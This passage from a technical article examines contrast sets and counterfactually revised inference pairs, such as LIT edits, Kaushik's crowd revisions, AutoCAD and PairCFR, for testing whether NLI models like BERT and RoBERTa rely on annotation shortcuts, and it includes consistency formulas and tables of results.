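| Some animals are outdoors | Entailment | Entailment |
| Some animals are outdoors with their owner | Neutral | Entailment |
| Some animals are indoors | Contradiction | Entailment |

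The model gets one item in three right, but it gets no credit for the set under the stricter measure that Gardner and colleagues recommend. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which every answer is correct:

$$\text{contrast consistency} = \frac{\text{sets with every item labelled correctly}}{\text{all sets}}$$

Suppose two models are tested on three sets of three items, and each labels six of the nine items correctly. The first model's consistency is 0% if it makes one mistake in every set, while the second's is 67% if all its mistakes are in the same set.

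Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, but not for SNLI or MNLI. PERSPECTRUM, where a model decides whether one statement supports or opposes another, is perhaps the closest of the ten to inference. RoBERTa scored 90.3% on its original test set and 85.7% on the edited items, with a consistency of 78.8%. On NLVR2, where a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photos, LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test set and 61.1% on the edited items, with a consistency of 30.1%. Scores were lower on the edited items for all ten datasets, by up to 26 points. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* still found a gap with the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5.

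The edited items do not seem to be much harder for people. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. A model's high score on the edited items doesn't prove that it has the right boundary, because the edits cover only a few of the possible inputs near each item. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power," meaning that they can reveal a fault but can't rule one out.

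### The consistency that a given accuracy allows

Consistency is never higher than accuracy, and part of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose a test has 100 sets of two items and a model gets 150 of the 200 items right. Its 50 mistakes can spoil at most 50 sets, so its consistency is at least 50%. Its 150 correct answers can complete at most 75 sets, so its consistency is at most 75%. In general, for sets of $k$ items and an accuracy of $\alpha$,

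$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - k(1-\alpha)\bigr) \;\le\; \text{consistency} \;\le\; \alpha$$

With sets of three, a model with 75% accuracy can have a consistency anywhere from 25% to 75%. With sets of six, as in *ScoNe*, the range is 0% to 75%. Consistency scores from tests with different set sizes are therefore not comparable.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a measure that takes accuracy into account. For $n$ sets of two items and $a$ correct answers, they count every way of distributing the correct answers over the items and treat all of them as equally likely. The probability of exactly $c$ fully correct sets is then

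$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The first factor in the numerator counts the ways to choose the fully correct sets, the second counts the ways to choose the sets with one correct answer, and the power of two counts the ways to pick the correct item in each of those. Relative consistency is the total probability of all values up to the model's own $c$.

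With three sets and four correct answers, there are 15 ways to distribute the answers. Twelve of them give one fully correct set and three give two. A model with one fully correct set has a relative consistency of 80%, and a model with two has 100%. (With so few sets, even the worst possible result gets a high score.)

Johnson and Marasović apply relative consistency to two imaginary models on 100 sets of two. The first model has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and the second is higher on both, with 75% and 55%. If correct answers were spread randomly across the sets, the first model would average about 42 fully correct sets and the second about 56. The first model's 45 is therefore above expectation, and the second model's 55 is slightly below. Their relative consistencies are 93.0% and 37.1%.

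This helps find shortcuts because a model that follows a cue the edit left in place gets one item right and the other wrong, so its consistency is low for its accuracy. Two of the models that Gardner and colleagues tested, a grammatical parser and a reading-comprehension model, have almost the same consistency (17.3% and 17.6%) but very different relative consistency. The parser's average accuracy is 55.3%, which would give a consistency of about 31% by chance, and its relative consistency is close to zero. The reading model's accuracy is 40.1%, and its relative consistency is 97.8%.

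The parser had to attach a phrase to either the verb or the noun before it. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase beginning with "with" modifies "demanded", while in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", it modifies "talks". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser mostly relied on the words "demanded talks with" and ignored what came next.

Johnson and Marasović also report results for two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model, on a reading test about negation. In each contrast set, an edit changes what the negation applies to. The "large" version has 66.8% accuracy, 42.9% consistency and 17.1% relative consistency. The version with 3 billion parameters has 74.2%, 56.1% and 80.8% on the same measures. The larger model therefore gained more consistency than its higher accuracy would give by chance, as one would expect if scale weakened a shortcut.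 But this is only one pair of models on one kind of edit, and the test is not NLI.

Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that the measure also assumes all items are equally difficult. If some sets contain harder sentences than others, mistakes will cluster in those sets and raise relative consistency even if the model understands no better. Edits that keep the label raise it too, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions is either right on both or wrong on both. When the edit only paraphrased the negation, both sizes of UnifiedQA-v2 reached 100%.

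### How LIT edits a pair

For SNLI, crowd workers have revised pairs by hand, and *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) mentions inference contrast sets written by text-generation models. LIT, the method by Li and colleagues, uses a grammar instead. Experts took one to three minutes per edit for most of Gardner and colleagues' datasets, while LIT can produce tens of thousands of edited pairs automatically. It works in five steps:

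1. Parse each sentence with the English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand over more than twenty years. The result includes a representation of the meaning, with a list of predicates, their arguments and features such as tense.
2. Change that representation with a rule. To turn "Alice saw Bob" into an it-cleft, the rule adds a predicate for "it is ... who" and links it to Alice and to the act of seeing.
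3. Generate every sentence that the grammar allows for the new meaning. A string such as "Alice may will see Bob" never appears, because the grammar rejects it.
4. Rank the candidates with the language model GPT-2 and keep the most fluent one.
5. Assign the label by a rule that depends on the edit and the original label.

Gardner and colleagues advise against automatic edits that change the label, since working out the new label usually requires a model that can already do the task. Li and colleagues avoid this by choosing edits that should have the same effect on the label of any pair. Adding "may" to the premise turns entailment and contradiction into neutral, because "Alice may be driving a car" leaves open what she is actually doing. Putting one sentence in the future and the other in the past also makes the pair neutral. Turning both sentences into it-clefts or passives leaves the label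 unchanged.

As a result, the correct answer to every pair with a label-changing edit is "neutral", so a model that always answers "neutral" scores 100% on these pairs. The antonymy stress test has the same flaw because its correct answer is always "contradiction". Such a model's errors show up only on the original pairs, so the two scores should be reported together.

### Results for RoBERTa-large

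The table shows RoBERTa-large on matched MNLI. The fourth and fifth columns give its accuracy after ordinary training, and the last gives its accuracy after Li and colleagues added edited pairs to the training data.

| Edit | Correct label | Pairs (approx.) | Original pairs | Edited pairs | Edited pairs, after training on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future premise, past hypothesis | Neutral | 220 | 93.2 | 5.4 | 99.1 |
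| Past premise, future hypothesis | Neutral | 260 | 91.6 | 42.0 | 99.6 |
| "May" in the premise | Neutral | 1,000 | 90.9 | 15.1 | 99.1 |
| It-cleft in both | Unchanged | 1,000 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| Passive in both | Unchanged | 240 | 95.3 | 91.0 | 91.9 |

(The first two rows follow Li and colleagues' worked examples. One sentence in their text gives the tenses the other way round.)

A model that ignored the edits and repeated its original answers would do well on the last two rows and fail nearly every pair in the first three. RoBERTa's results are close to this pattern, except when the hypothesis is in the future tense. It may do better there because hypotheses about the future resemble the plans and motives that crowd workers added to make neutral pairs, in which case part of the 42.0% would come from a shortcut.

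Li and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that models rely on word overlap, but overlap can explain only some of them. A model that answers "entailment" whenever overlap is high will fail a pair that was edited so that it is no longer an entailment. But one of their examples changes "Alice is driving a car" to "Alice may be driving a car", with "Alice is playing piano" as the hypothesis. These sentences share little beyond "Alice", so a model that still answers "contradiction" is relying on something else. Separate scores for pairs that began as entailments and pairs that began as contradictions would show how much overlap contributes, but Li and colleagues do not report them.

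They also suggest that the models had seen too few such sentences. Of the MNLI sentences that LIT could edit, only 0.58% contain this use of "may" and 2.95% are in the future tense. But it-clefts are even rarer, at 0.23%, and RoBERTa gets 85.2% of the it-cleft pairs right, so rarity alone can't be the problem. A model can handle a rare construction by ignoring it if the construction doesn't affect the label. RoBERTa's results on negation in *ScoNe* follow the same pattern, and again a missing skill is at least as good an explanation as a learned cue.

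Strange grammar in the edited sentences is unlikely to have caused the low scores. Three annotators judged 50 sentences for each edit, and at least two accepted all the sentences with "may", all those in the future tense and 96% of those in the past tense.

### Doubtful labels and missing sentences

The labels are less reliable than the grammar. Three experts checked 100 edited pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels for label-preserving edits but only 76% for label-changing ones. Li and colleagues note that their rule fails on "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating", which contradict each other even though the tenses differ, because someone who has died can't eat later.

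The tense rule also conflicts with SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene, because one event can't be both in the past and in the future. Under that assumption, "contradiction" is a defensible answer for many of these pairs.

Bad labels still can't account for most of the errors. RoBERTa gets 84.9% of the "may" pairs wrong. If 24% of the labels are wrong and each one marks a correct answer as an error, the model makes real errors on 61% of the pairs. The same calculation gives 71% for pairs with a future premise and a past hypothesis. These estimates are rough, because the 76% agreement rate covers all the label-changing edits. The three agreement rates imply that about 80 of the 100 sampled pairs had such an edit, so agreement on "may" alone could be well above or below 76%.

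Coverage is another limitation. LIT edited both sentences in only 21.0% of MNLI pairs and 19.7% of SNLI pairs, and the numbers for single edits are smaller. According to the notes to the released data, *LIT auto gen contrast set*, sentences are missing because the parser sometimes failed. It fails more often on complicated sentences, so the remaining pairs are probably simpler than average. RoBERTa's accuracy on their original versions is between 91% and 95%, compared with 90.0% on the whole matched set. That makes its failure on the edited versions more striking, but the results may not carry over to long sentences.

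### What training on the edits teaches

After training on edited pairs, RoBERTa scores about 99% on all three label-changing edits and stays at 90% on ordinary MNLI. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model better understands "may" and tense, but they acknowledge that it may have memorised that these forms go with "neutral".

The agreement rate makes memorisation the more likely explanation. A model that judged meaning as the experts do would match only about 76% of the labels. RoBERTa matches 99%, so it must follow the rule on most of the pairs where the experts reject the label.

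The edited training data certainly contain a new cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no single word should predict the label in a task that requires language understanding. To find words that do, they compare the share $\hat{p}$ of a word's $n$ occurrences that have a given label with the share $p_0$ expected by chance:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

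Li and colleagues added about 13,000 MNLI pairs with "may" in the premise, all labeled neutral by rule. With an observed neutral rate of $\hat{p} = 1$ and a chance rate of $p_0 = 1/3$, those pairs alone give $z \approx 161$ for the association between "may" and the neutral label. The strict threshold in *Competency Problems* is about 5 for SNLI, which has 28,000 different words. Adding these edits therefore creates a very strong annotation artifact, much like the association between "nobody" and contradiction that crowd workers introduced.

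Li and colleagues' best evidence against memorisation comes from combined edits. They trained RoBERTa only on single edits, then tested it on pairs with two, such as a change of tense and a passive. Accuracy on the two tense–passive combinations rose from 6.8% to 94.9% and from 32.8% to 98.4%. They conclude that the model learned something systematic. But all these pairs are also neutral, so a model that answers "neutral" whenever the tenses differ would get them right too.

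The scores are lower, at 76.1% and 87.5%, when the tense change is combined with an it-cleft. A learned cue could explain this too, because the it-clefts in the training data kept their original labels, which may have weakened the link between unusual forms and "neutral". The tense mismatch may also be harder to detect because an it-cleft puts a present-tense "is" at the start of both sentences, as in "It is Alice who will be driving a car".

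Better evidence would come from pairs that contain "may" but aren't neutral. For example, "Alice may be driving a car" entails "Alice may be driving a vehicle", but a model that had learned only the cue would label this pair neutral. Li and colleagues left for future work edits that add "may" to the hypothesis.

### Two meanings of consistency

Li and colleagues also report a score called consistency, but define it differently from Gardner and colleagues. A model is consistent on a pair if it gives the original and edited versions the same label, whether or not that label is correct. This definition suits edits that keep the label, such as it-clefts and passives, but a perfect model would score 0% on edits that change it.

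The published figures can't have been calculated using this definition. After training on edits, RoBERTa gets 93.7% of the original pairs and 99.1% of the edited pairs right for a future premise and a past hypothesis, so it must get both versions right in at least 92.8% of cases. The two versions have different correct labels, so its answers must also differ in those cases. Its consistency should therefore be at most 7.2%, but the paper reports 92.8%.

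The numbers look more like the share of pairs on which the model got both versions right or both wrong. If $s$ is that share, $a$ the accuracy on the originals and $e$ the accuracy on the edited pairs, then the contrast consistency, in which both answers must be right, is

$$\frac{s + a + e - 1}{2}$$

Before training on edits, RoBERTa's consistency is 84% on it-clefts and 90% on passives, but only 8% on "may" and 2% on a future premise with a past hypothesis. Its average accuracy over the original and edited "may" pairs is 53%. With that accuracy, its consistency could be as low as 6%, and would be about 28% if its mistakes were spread at random. The actual 8% is close to the minimum. The model keeps its answer when it should change it, as Gardner and colleagues' parser did.

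### Synonyms, paraphrases and edits by language models

Some tests described as contrast sets use edits meant to keep the label. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, Sanwal (2024) replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms from WordNet and checked the results by hand for grammar and coherence. Despite the title, Sanwal tested only ELECTRA-small, a transformer small enough to run on a single GPU. Its accuracy fell from 89.9% on SNLI to 72.5% on the edited pairs. Further training on similar edits raised accuracy on the edited pairs to 85.5% (the paper's introduction gives 87.5%).

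Many of the replacements may not be synonyms in context. In one example, the premise describes a man talking on a cellphone, and the hypothesis changes from "A man talks on a cellphone" to "A man babbles on a cellphone". Sanwal counts "neutral" as an error, but talking doesn't entail babbling. In another, a woman is painting stars on a picture of a flag, and the hypothesis changes from "The woman is sewing" to "The woman is a tailor". Someone who is painting isn't sewing, but she could be a tailor, so "neutral" is again the better answer. A third replacement produces the ungrammatical "A woman in a tartan shirt grin on a crowded sidewalk".

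Sanwal doesn't report how often people agreed with the labels, so we can't tell how much of the 17-point fall comes from the model's errors rather than wrong labels. Even with perfect labels, a fall could have several causes, such as an edit that removed a cue word or introduced a word that a small model hasn't learned. Because Sanwal tested only one model, the result isn't direct evidence about the effect of scale.

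In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and Van Durme (2023) built 1,126 paraphrased pairs to test whether models change their predictions when only the wording changes. The models changed 8% to 16% of their predictions. In Sanwal's test, ELECTRA-small must have changed at least 17% if the original and edited pairs match one to one. The comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ, but we would expect a higher figure if some of Sanwal's synonyms had changed the meaning.

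Large language models can also write the edits, though so far the evidence comes from other tasks. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) compared contrast sets for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The tested models often scored higher on edits by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original reviews, and the paper suggests that these edits may be too easy to be useful. A language model asked to make a review negative may well use the most obvious negative words, so a model that relies on such words would pass the test.

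## Counterfactually revised inference pairs

LIT applies the same edit to thousands of sentences, so a model can pass its test by learning the rule behind the edit. Hand-written revisions vary more. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct.

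### Four revisions of each pair

Workers saw a pair with its correct label and made a small number of changes to fit another label, leaving everything else alone. In one task they rewrote the hypothesis and kept the premise, once for each of the other two labels. In a separate task they rewrote the premise and kept the hypothesis. Each original pair therefore has four revisions, as in this set (spelling corrected):

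| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Wrecked ambulance being towed by a large tow truck | The firetruck was towed | Contradiction |
| Revised premise | Wrecked vehicle being towed by a large tow truck | The firetruck was towed | Neutral |
| Revised premise | Wrecked firetruck being towed by a large tow truck | The firetruck was towed | Entailment |
| Revised hypothesis | Wrecked ambulance being towed by a large tow truck | The ambulance was towed | Entailment |
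| Revised hypothesis | Wrecked ambulance being towed by a large tow truck | The white ambulance was towed | Neutral |

Three other workers checked each revised pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They kept a set only if all four revisions passed, which removed about 9% of the data. That left 2,266 originals and 9,064 revisions. The test split has 400 originals and 1,600 revisions, half with a revised premise and half with a revised hypothesis.

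Some of the revised pairs have wrong labels. In one released set, the premise and hypothesis both describe children forming a train with their wheelchairs. The original label is entailment, but a revision with the same two sentences is labeled neutral. In another set, the label becomes entailment when "Some kids" is changed to "A few kids", though this change doesn't make it certain that the children are wearing their soccer uniforms. Both errors are in revised premises, which may be harder to write than revised hypotheses. Neutral SNLI hypotheses often add a motive or a detail, and a small change to a photo caption rarely makes such an addition certain.

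### What a fixed hypothesis guarantees

The hypothesis "The firetruck was towed" appears with three premises and has a different label with each one. A hypothesis-only classifier receives the same input every time, so it predicts the same label and is right once. Its accuracy on the original and revised premises together is therefore exactly one third, whatever cues the hypotheses contain.

However, Kaushik and colleagues report scores on the revised premises without the originals. If the classifier's answer matches the original label, it gets both revised pairs wrong. If not, it gets one of the two right. With an accuracy of $a$ on the originals, its accuracy on the revised premises is

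$$\frac{1-a}{2}$$

and adding the originals back gives

$$\frac{1}{3}\,a + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

So on the revised premises alone, a classifier that exploits the original cues better scores lower, and no classifier that ignores the premise can score above 50%. The table compares the scores this formula predicts with those of a recurrent network that was given only hypotheses.

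| Training data | Originals | Revised premises | Formula | Revised hypotheses | All revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 originals | 69.0 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 53.2 | 34.3 |
| 8,300 originals | 60.2 | 20.5 | 19.9 | 46.6 | 33.6 |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 44.0 | 25.8 | 28.0 | 43.2 | 34.5 |
| 6,600 revisions | 32.4 | 35.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 34.2 |

(The small mismatches may arise because the first column seems to cover more of the SNLI test set than the 400 originals that workers revised.)

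The revised premises thus resemble the hard subset, where the cue also tends to point to a wrong label. The guarantee applies only to classifiers that ignore the premise, so it doesn't rule out the word-overlap shortcut or new cues in the premises. When workers revised a premise to make a pair neutral, the words they inserted most often included "person", "near" and "something", none of which is among the top ten insertions for the other labels. A vaguer premise can be a good reason to answer "neutral", as when "vehicle" replaces "ambulance" above. But a model could also learn to answer "neutral" whenever the premise is vague, without comparing it with the hypothesis.

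### Revised hypotheses bring back old cues

When the premise stays fixed and the hypothesis changes, a classifier that reads only the premise is guaranteed to score one third. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis can still score higher, because each label comes with a different hypothesis. The revised hypotheses may also contain artifacts, since they are written to fit a known label, which is how the original workers introduced artifacts.

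After training on all of SNLI, the hypothesis-only network scores 53.2% on the revised hypotheses. That is 16 points below its score on the originals but 20 above chance, so the old cues are weaker but still useful. Some of the inserted words are familiar kinds of cues. "No" is on both top-ten lists of insertions for revisions to contradiction, and on none of the lists for entailment or neutral. "Old" is only on the two lists for neutral, and resembles the modifiers that workers added to neutral hypotheses in SNLI. The lists can't show how strong these cues are, because they rank words by frequency and consist mostly of common words such as "man" and "people".

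The third row of the table gives stronger evidence. In that training set, each original hypothesis appears once with every label, so a network that doesn't see the premise can learn nothing useful from those sentences. It still scores 44.0% on the original hypotheses and 43.2% on the revised ones. It probably learned cues from the revised hypotheses, each of which usually appears with only one label.

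Kaushik and colleagues instead attribute the network's success mainly to the original data, because its accuracy falls to about a third when they leave that data out. The design could also explain the fall. Without the originals, the revised premises pair each hypothesis with every label except its original one. This teaches the network a reversed cue, which roughly cancels the cues in the revised hypotheses.

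Pooling the two kinds of revision hides the same conflict. The network trained on all of SNLI scores 15.4% on the kind where the cues do harm and 53.2% on the kind where they help. These average to 34.3% on the pooled set, which looks like guessing.

### BERT on revised premises and hypotheses

Kaushik and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on full pairs:

| Training data | Originals | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
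|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 3,300 revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

BERT trained on all of SNLI has a gap of 36 points on revised premises and 16 on revised hypotheses. It gets 54.3% of the revised-premise pairs right, far above the 15.4% it would get by copying the hypothesis-only network, so it clearly uses the premise. Adding ordinary training data helps less on the revisions than on the originals. Increasing the training set from 8,300 to 500,000 pairs cuts errors by 57% on the originals, but by only 18% on revised premises and 24% on revised hypotheses.

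A rough calculation shows how much of the difference between the two kinds of revision could come from hypothesis cues. Suppose BERT works out some pairs correctly and answers the rest as the hypothesis-only network would. If $B$ is BERT's accuracy on a test and $b$ is the network's, the share of pairs that BERT can't work out is

$$u = \frac{1-B}{1-b}$$

This gives 31% for the originals, 54% for revised premises and 55% for revised hypotheses. The last two figures are almost equal, so the 20-point difference between BERT's scores is about what we would expect if it fell back on hypothesis cues equally often in both revised sets. The rise from 31% to about 55% needs another explanation, such as harder pairs or wrong labels. Unusual wording is a less likely cause, because BERT did about as well as always guessing "revised" when it was trained to tell originals from revisions.

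A model can also fail on a revised premise without using a cue. In one example, a girl "has a tennis ball in her left pocket", which entails that the ball is in her pocket. The revision deletes "in her left pocket", so the correct label becomes neutral. A model may still predict "entailment" because it fails to detect that the evidence is missing or because it follows a cue for entailment in the hypothesis. Separate scores for hypotheses whose cues suggest a label other than the original one would help distinguish these errors.

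BERT trained only on revised premises scores 66.3% on new revised premises but only 50.6% on originals. Its training pairs lacked the original label for each hypothesis, so it could improve its score by using the hypothesis cues in reverse and avoiding the label they suggest. This lowers accuracy on ordinary pairs. Adding the originals to the training data makes the reversed cue much less useful, and accuracy on originals rises to 73.5%.

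### Scores for larger models

In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained four models on 20,000 ordinary SNLI pairs as a baseline for their own method. The table gives the models' scores on SNLI and on the 1,600 revised test pairs.

| Model | SNLI | Revised pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.8 | 61.3 | 23.6 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 66.8 | 19.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.0 | 68.3 | 19.7 |
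| RoBERTa-large | 89.4 | 73.6 | 15.9 |

The gap between the two tests shrinks by almost eight points from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, but errors fall by about the same proportion on both, 30% on SNLI and 32% on the revised pairs. Size alone appears to help slightly more on the revised pairs. BERT-large makes 9% fewer errors than BERT-base on SNLI and 14% fewer on the revised pairs, and RoBERTa-large makes 12% and 17% fewer than RoBERTa-base. Variation between training runs could account for differences this small.

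Wrong labels don't obviously change the comparison. If they make every model fail on 10% of the revised pairs and 4% of the SNLI pairs, the remaining errors fall by 43% on the revised pairs and 41% on SNLI.

These pooled scores are poor evidence about hypothesis cues, since a cue that lowers the score on revised premises raises it on revised hypotheses. The difference between the two scores is more informative, as it is for easy and hard pairs. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports both for RoBERTa-base, which scored 81.4% on originals, 51.5% on revised premises and 68.2% on revised hypotheses. The difference is 16.7 points, compared with 19.8 for BERT-base trained on 1,670 originals. If RoBERTa-base trained on the same originals, as seems likely, its error rate on the originals is a third lower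 than BERT-base's, but its difference between the two kinds of revision is only about a sixth smaller. This weakly supports the claim that more pretraining text helps a model drop these cues, and it doesn't cover the large models.

### Does training on revisions help elsewhere?

Kaushik and colleagues also proposed using revised pairs as training data. With 8,300 training pairs, replacing most of the ordinary pairs with revisions raised BERT's accuracy on the pooled revisions from 55.4% to 67.1% and lowered it on the originals from 77.8% to 73.5%. BERT can therefore learn to handle such revisions, but the training and test revisions followed the same instructions and have the same structure, so the gain may not extend to other tests.

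Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, therefore measured success on other data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on Kaushik's 8,300 originals and revisions, on random SNLI samples of the same size, or on only the 1,700 originals that workers had revised. They then tested the models on MNLI, the stress tests and NLI Diagnostics. On MNLI, training with revisions was better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The other results were mostly similar. (The models also scored below 3% on HANS, presumably on its non-entailed half.)

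Less varied wording may be part of the reason. The dataset with revisions has about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Workers change as little as possible when they revise a pair, so each extra pair exposes the model to less new language.

On the negation stress test, the models trained with revisions did worse than both other groups. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. The list of inserted words is consistent with this, but the stress test also lowers word overlap, which could explain the worse results instead.

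Later results in *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) help separate the two explanations. The table compares three approaches using equal amounts of training data: training on ordinary pairs, ordinary training on originals and revisions, and the PairCFR method. The average covers both parts of MNLI and three stress tests.

| Model and training | MNLI matched | Word overlap | Negation | Average |
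|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary pairs | 57.4 | 50.8 | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| BERT-base, with revisions | 58.5 | 54.7 | 35.4 | 52.7 |
| BERT-base, PairCFR | 60.5 | 59.2 | 39.2 | 55.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary pairs | 70.4 | 61.8 | 52.5 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, with revisions | 70.4 | 64.8 | 45.8 | 63.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, PairCFR | 71.8 | 65.9 | 55.2 | 66.8 |

Ordinary training with revisions lowers accuracy when the added phrase contains "not" and raises it when the phrase is "and true is true". SBERT, a BERT variant for comparing sentences, shows the same pattern, losing 10 points on negation and gaining 7 on word overlap. Both phrases reduce overlap, so the opposite results suggest that the word "not" causes the drop, which supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion. Scores vary by several points between runs, but all three models change in the same direction.

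PairCFR is meant to stop models from concentrating on the edited words. Qiu and colleagues explain the problem with a simplified model. Let $x_r$ be the part of an input that the worker revised, $c_r$ its replacement and $x_c$ the part that stays the same. If the model gives these parts the weights $w_r$ and $w_c$, its scores for the original and the revision differ by

$$(w_r x_r + w_c x_c) - (w_r c_r + w_c x_c) = w_r(x_r - c_r)$$

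An original pair and its revision differ only in the edited words, so the model can separate them only through those words, even if the right answer depends on how they relate to the rest of the text. PairCFR puts each original in the same training batch as its revisions and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of pairs with the same label and pushes apart those of pairs with different labels. The batch also contains unrelated sentences, which encourages the model to use more than the edited words.

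PairCFR does better than ordinary training on the tests that Huang and colleagues had used as evidence against revisions, but the gains are modest. On matched MNLI, it beats training on ordinary pairs by 3.0 points for BERT and 1.5 for RoBERTa. Some of RoBERTa's average gain may come from the contrastive loss alone, because another contrastive method averaged 65.9% using machine-paraphrased originals and no revisions. That method gave almost no improvement for BERT, so the revisions seem to matter more there.

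Qiu and colleagues also report that T5-base trained on 8,300 originals and revisions beat the same model trained on 20,000 originals, averaging 64.5% against 61.2%. Most of that advantage comes from the word-overlap test, where it scored 67.1% against 52.9%. The difference is 1.5 points on matched MNLI and 0.1 on negation. This is good evidence that revisions can help a model deal with an irrelevant phrase, but weaker evidence that they improve inference in general.

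### AutoCAD's automatic revisions

AutoCAD replaces the workers with models. A RoBERTa-large classifier trained on SNLI finds the words that most affect its answer. A T5-large generator, trained to avoid restoring the original words, then fills those positions to fit a different label. Finally, the classifier labels the revision, and AutoCAD keeps it only if that label matches the requested one.

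Wen and colleagues tested models on Kaushik's revisions, MNLI, the stress tests, NLI Diagnostics, and the single-word replacements of Glockner and colleagues. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from adding human or automatic revisions to the 20,000 SNLI pairs.

| Model | Revised pairs, human revisions | Revised pairs, AutoCAD | MNLI matched, human revisions | MNLI matched, AutoCAD |
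|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| BERT-large | 7.1 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 7.3 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 4.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Human revisions help much more on revised pairs than on MNLI, as expected if part of what models learn from them is specific to that kind of test. AutoCAD's gains on MNLI are larger, especially for BERT. But the comparison doesn't answer Huang and colleagues' objection, because the baseline uses only the original 20,000 pairs, without an equally large addition of new SNLI pairs. Other automatic methods in the experiment also added data, but only by rewording the original pairs.

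The smaller models may also be learning from RoBERTa-large, which selected and checked the new pairs. That would explain why AutoCAD helps BERT-base most and helps RoBERTa-large less, since RoBERTa-large has no stronger model to learn from here. A smaller gain for a larger model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it had already dropped its shortcuts.

### Checking revisions made by machines

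AutoCAD's filter would be risky for building a test set. If its classifier relies on a shortcut, it can accept a revision that adds the cue for the requested label without changing the meaning enough to make that label correct. A model with the same shortcut would then pass. The generator can also reproduce patterns in the examples SNLI's workers wrote. One of its neutral revisions changes "The men riding together" to "The men ride to work", adding a purpose, which often goes with the neutral label in SNLI.

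*Truth or Twist?* (2025) examines how reliably different models can judge whether a revision written by a language model has changed the label, using three datasets that include SNLI. People also labelled a sample based on 45 revisions per dataset and could mark texts that fitted more than one label. This is a useful check for NLI, where a revised pair can fall between neutral and one of the other labels. With only 45 revisions, though, an estimated error rate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

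*UNMASK* (2026) tests text classifiers for shortcuts by editing their inputs. Unlike Kaushik's revisions, these edits should remove a suspected cue and keep the label, so a changed answer suggests that the classifier relied on the cue. A language model accepts or rejects each edit. A human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and found that 45 of the 50 edits to NLI pairs had kept the correct label. Most of the errors in the full sample were subtle shifts from entailment or contradiction to neutral.

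With 50 pairs, an observed rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%. If edits preserve the label in 90% of pairs, even a perfect classifier would change its answer on one edited pair in ten, and the test would wrongly count those changes as signs of a shortcut. For online comments, 49 of 50 labels held, which suggests that edits are more likely to change NLI labels by accident. A low rate of changed answers on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless people have checked the pairs on which the answer changed.

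## The same fine-tuned models on different tests

Wrong labels in an edited test set affect every model tested on it, so they matter less when comparing models of different sizes on the same pairs. Li and colleagues used LIT to make such a comparison. They fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large once each, with the same random seed, and tested all four on the ordinary development sets and on a transformed version of each. The table gives their accuracy on SNLI and matched MNLI.

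| Model | SNLI | SNLI, transformed | MNLI | MNLI, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 91.0 | 47.0 | 84.3 | 69.5 |
| BERT-large | 91.8 | 47.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.9 | 47.7 | 88.0 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.8 | 46.3 | 90.0 | 73.8 |

The two datasets seem to support opposite conclusions. From BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, SNLI accuracy rises by 1.9 points while accuracy on the transformed set falls slightly, so the larger model still seems to rely on a shortcut. On MNLI, accuracy rises by 5.7 points on the ordinary pairs and 4.3 on the transformed set, so better models seem to handle the edits better too.

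### What the transformed sets contain

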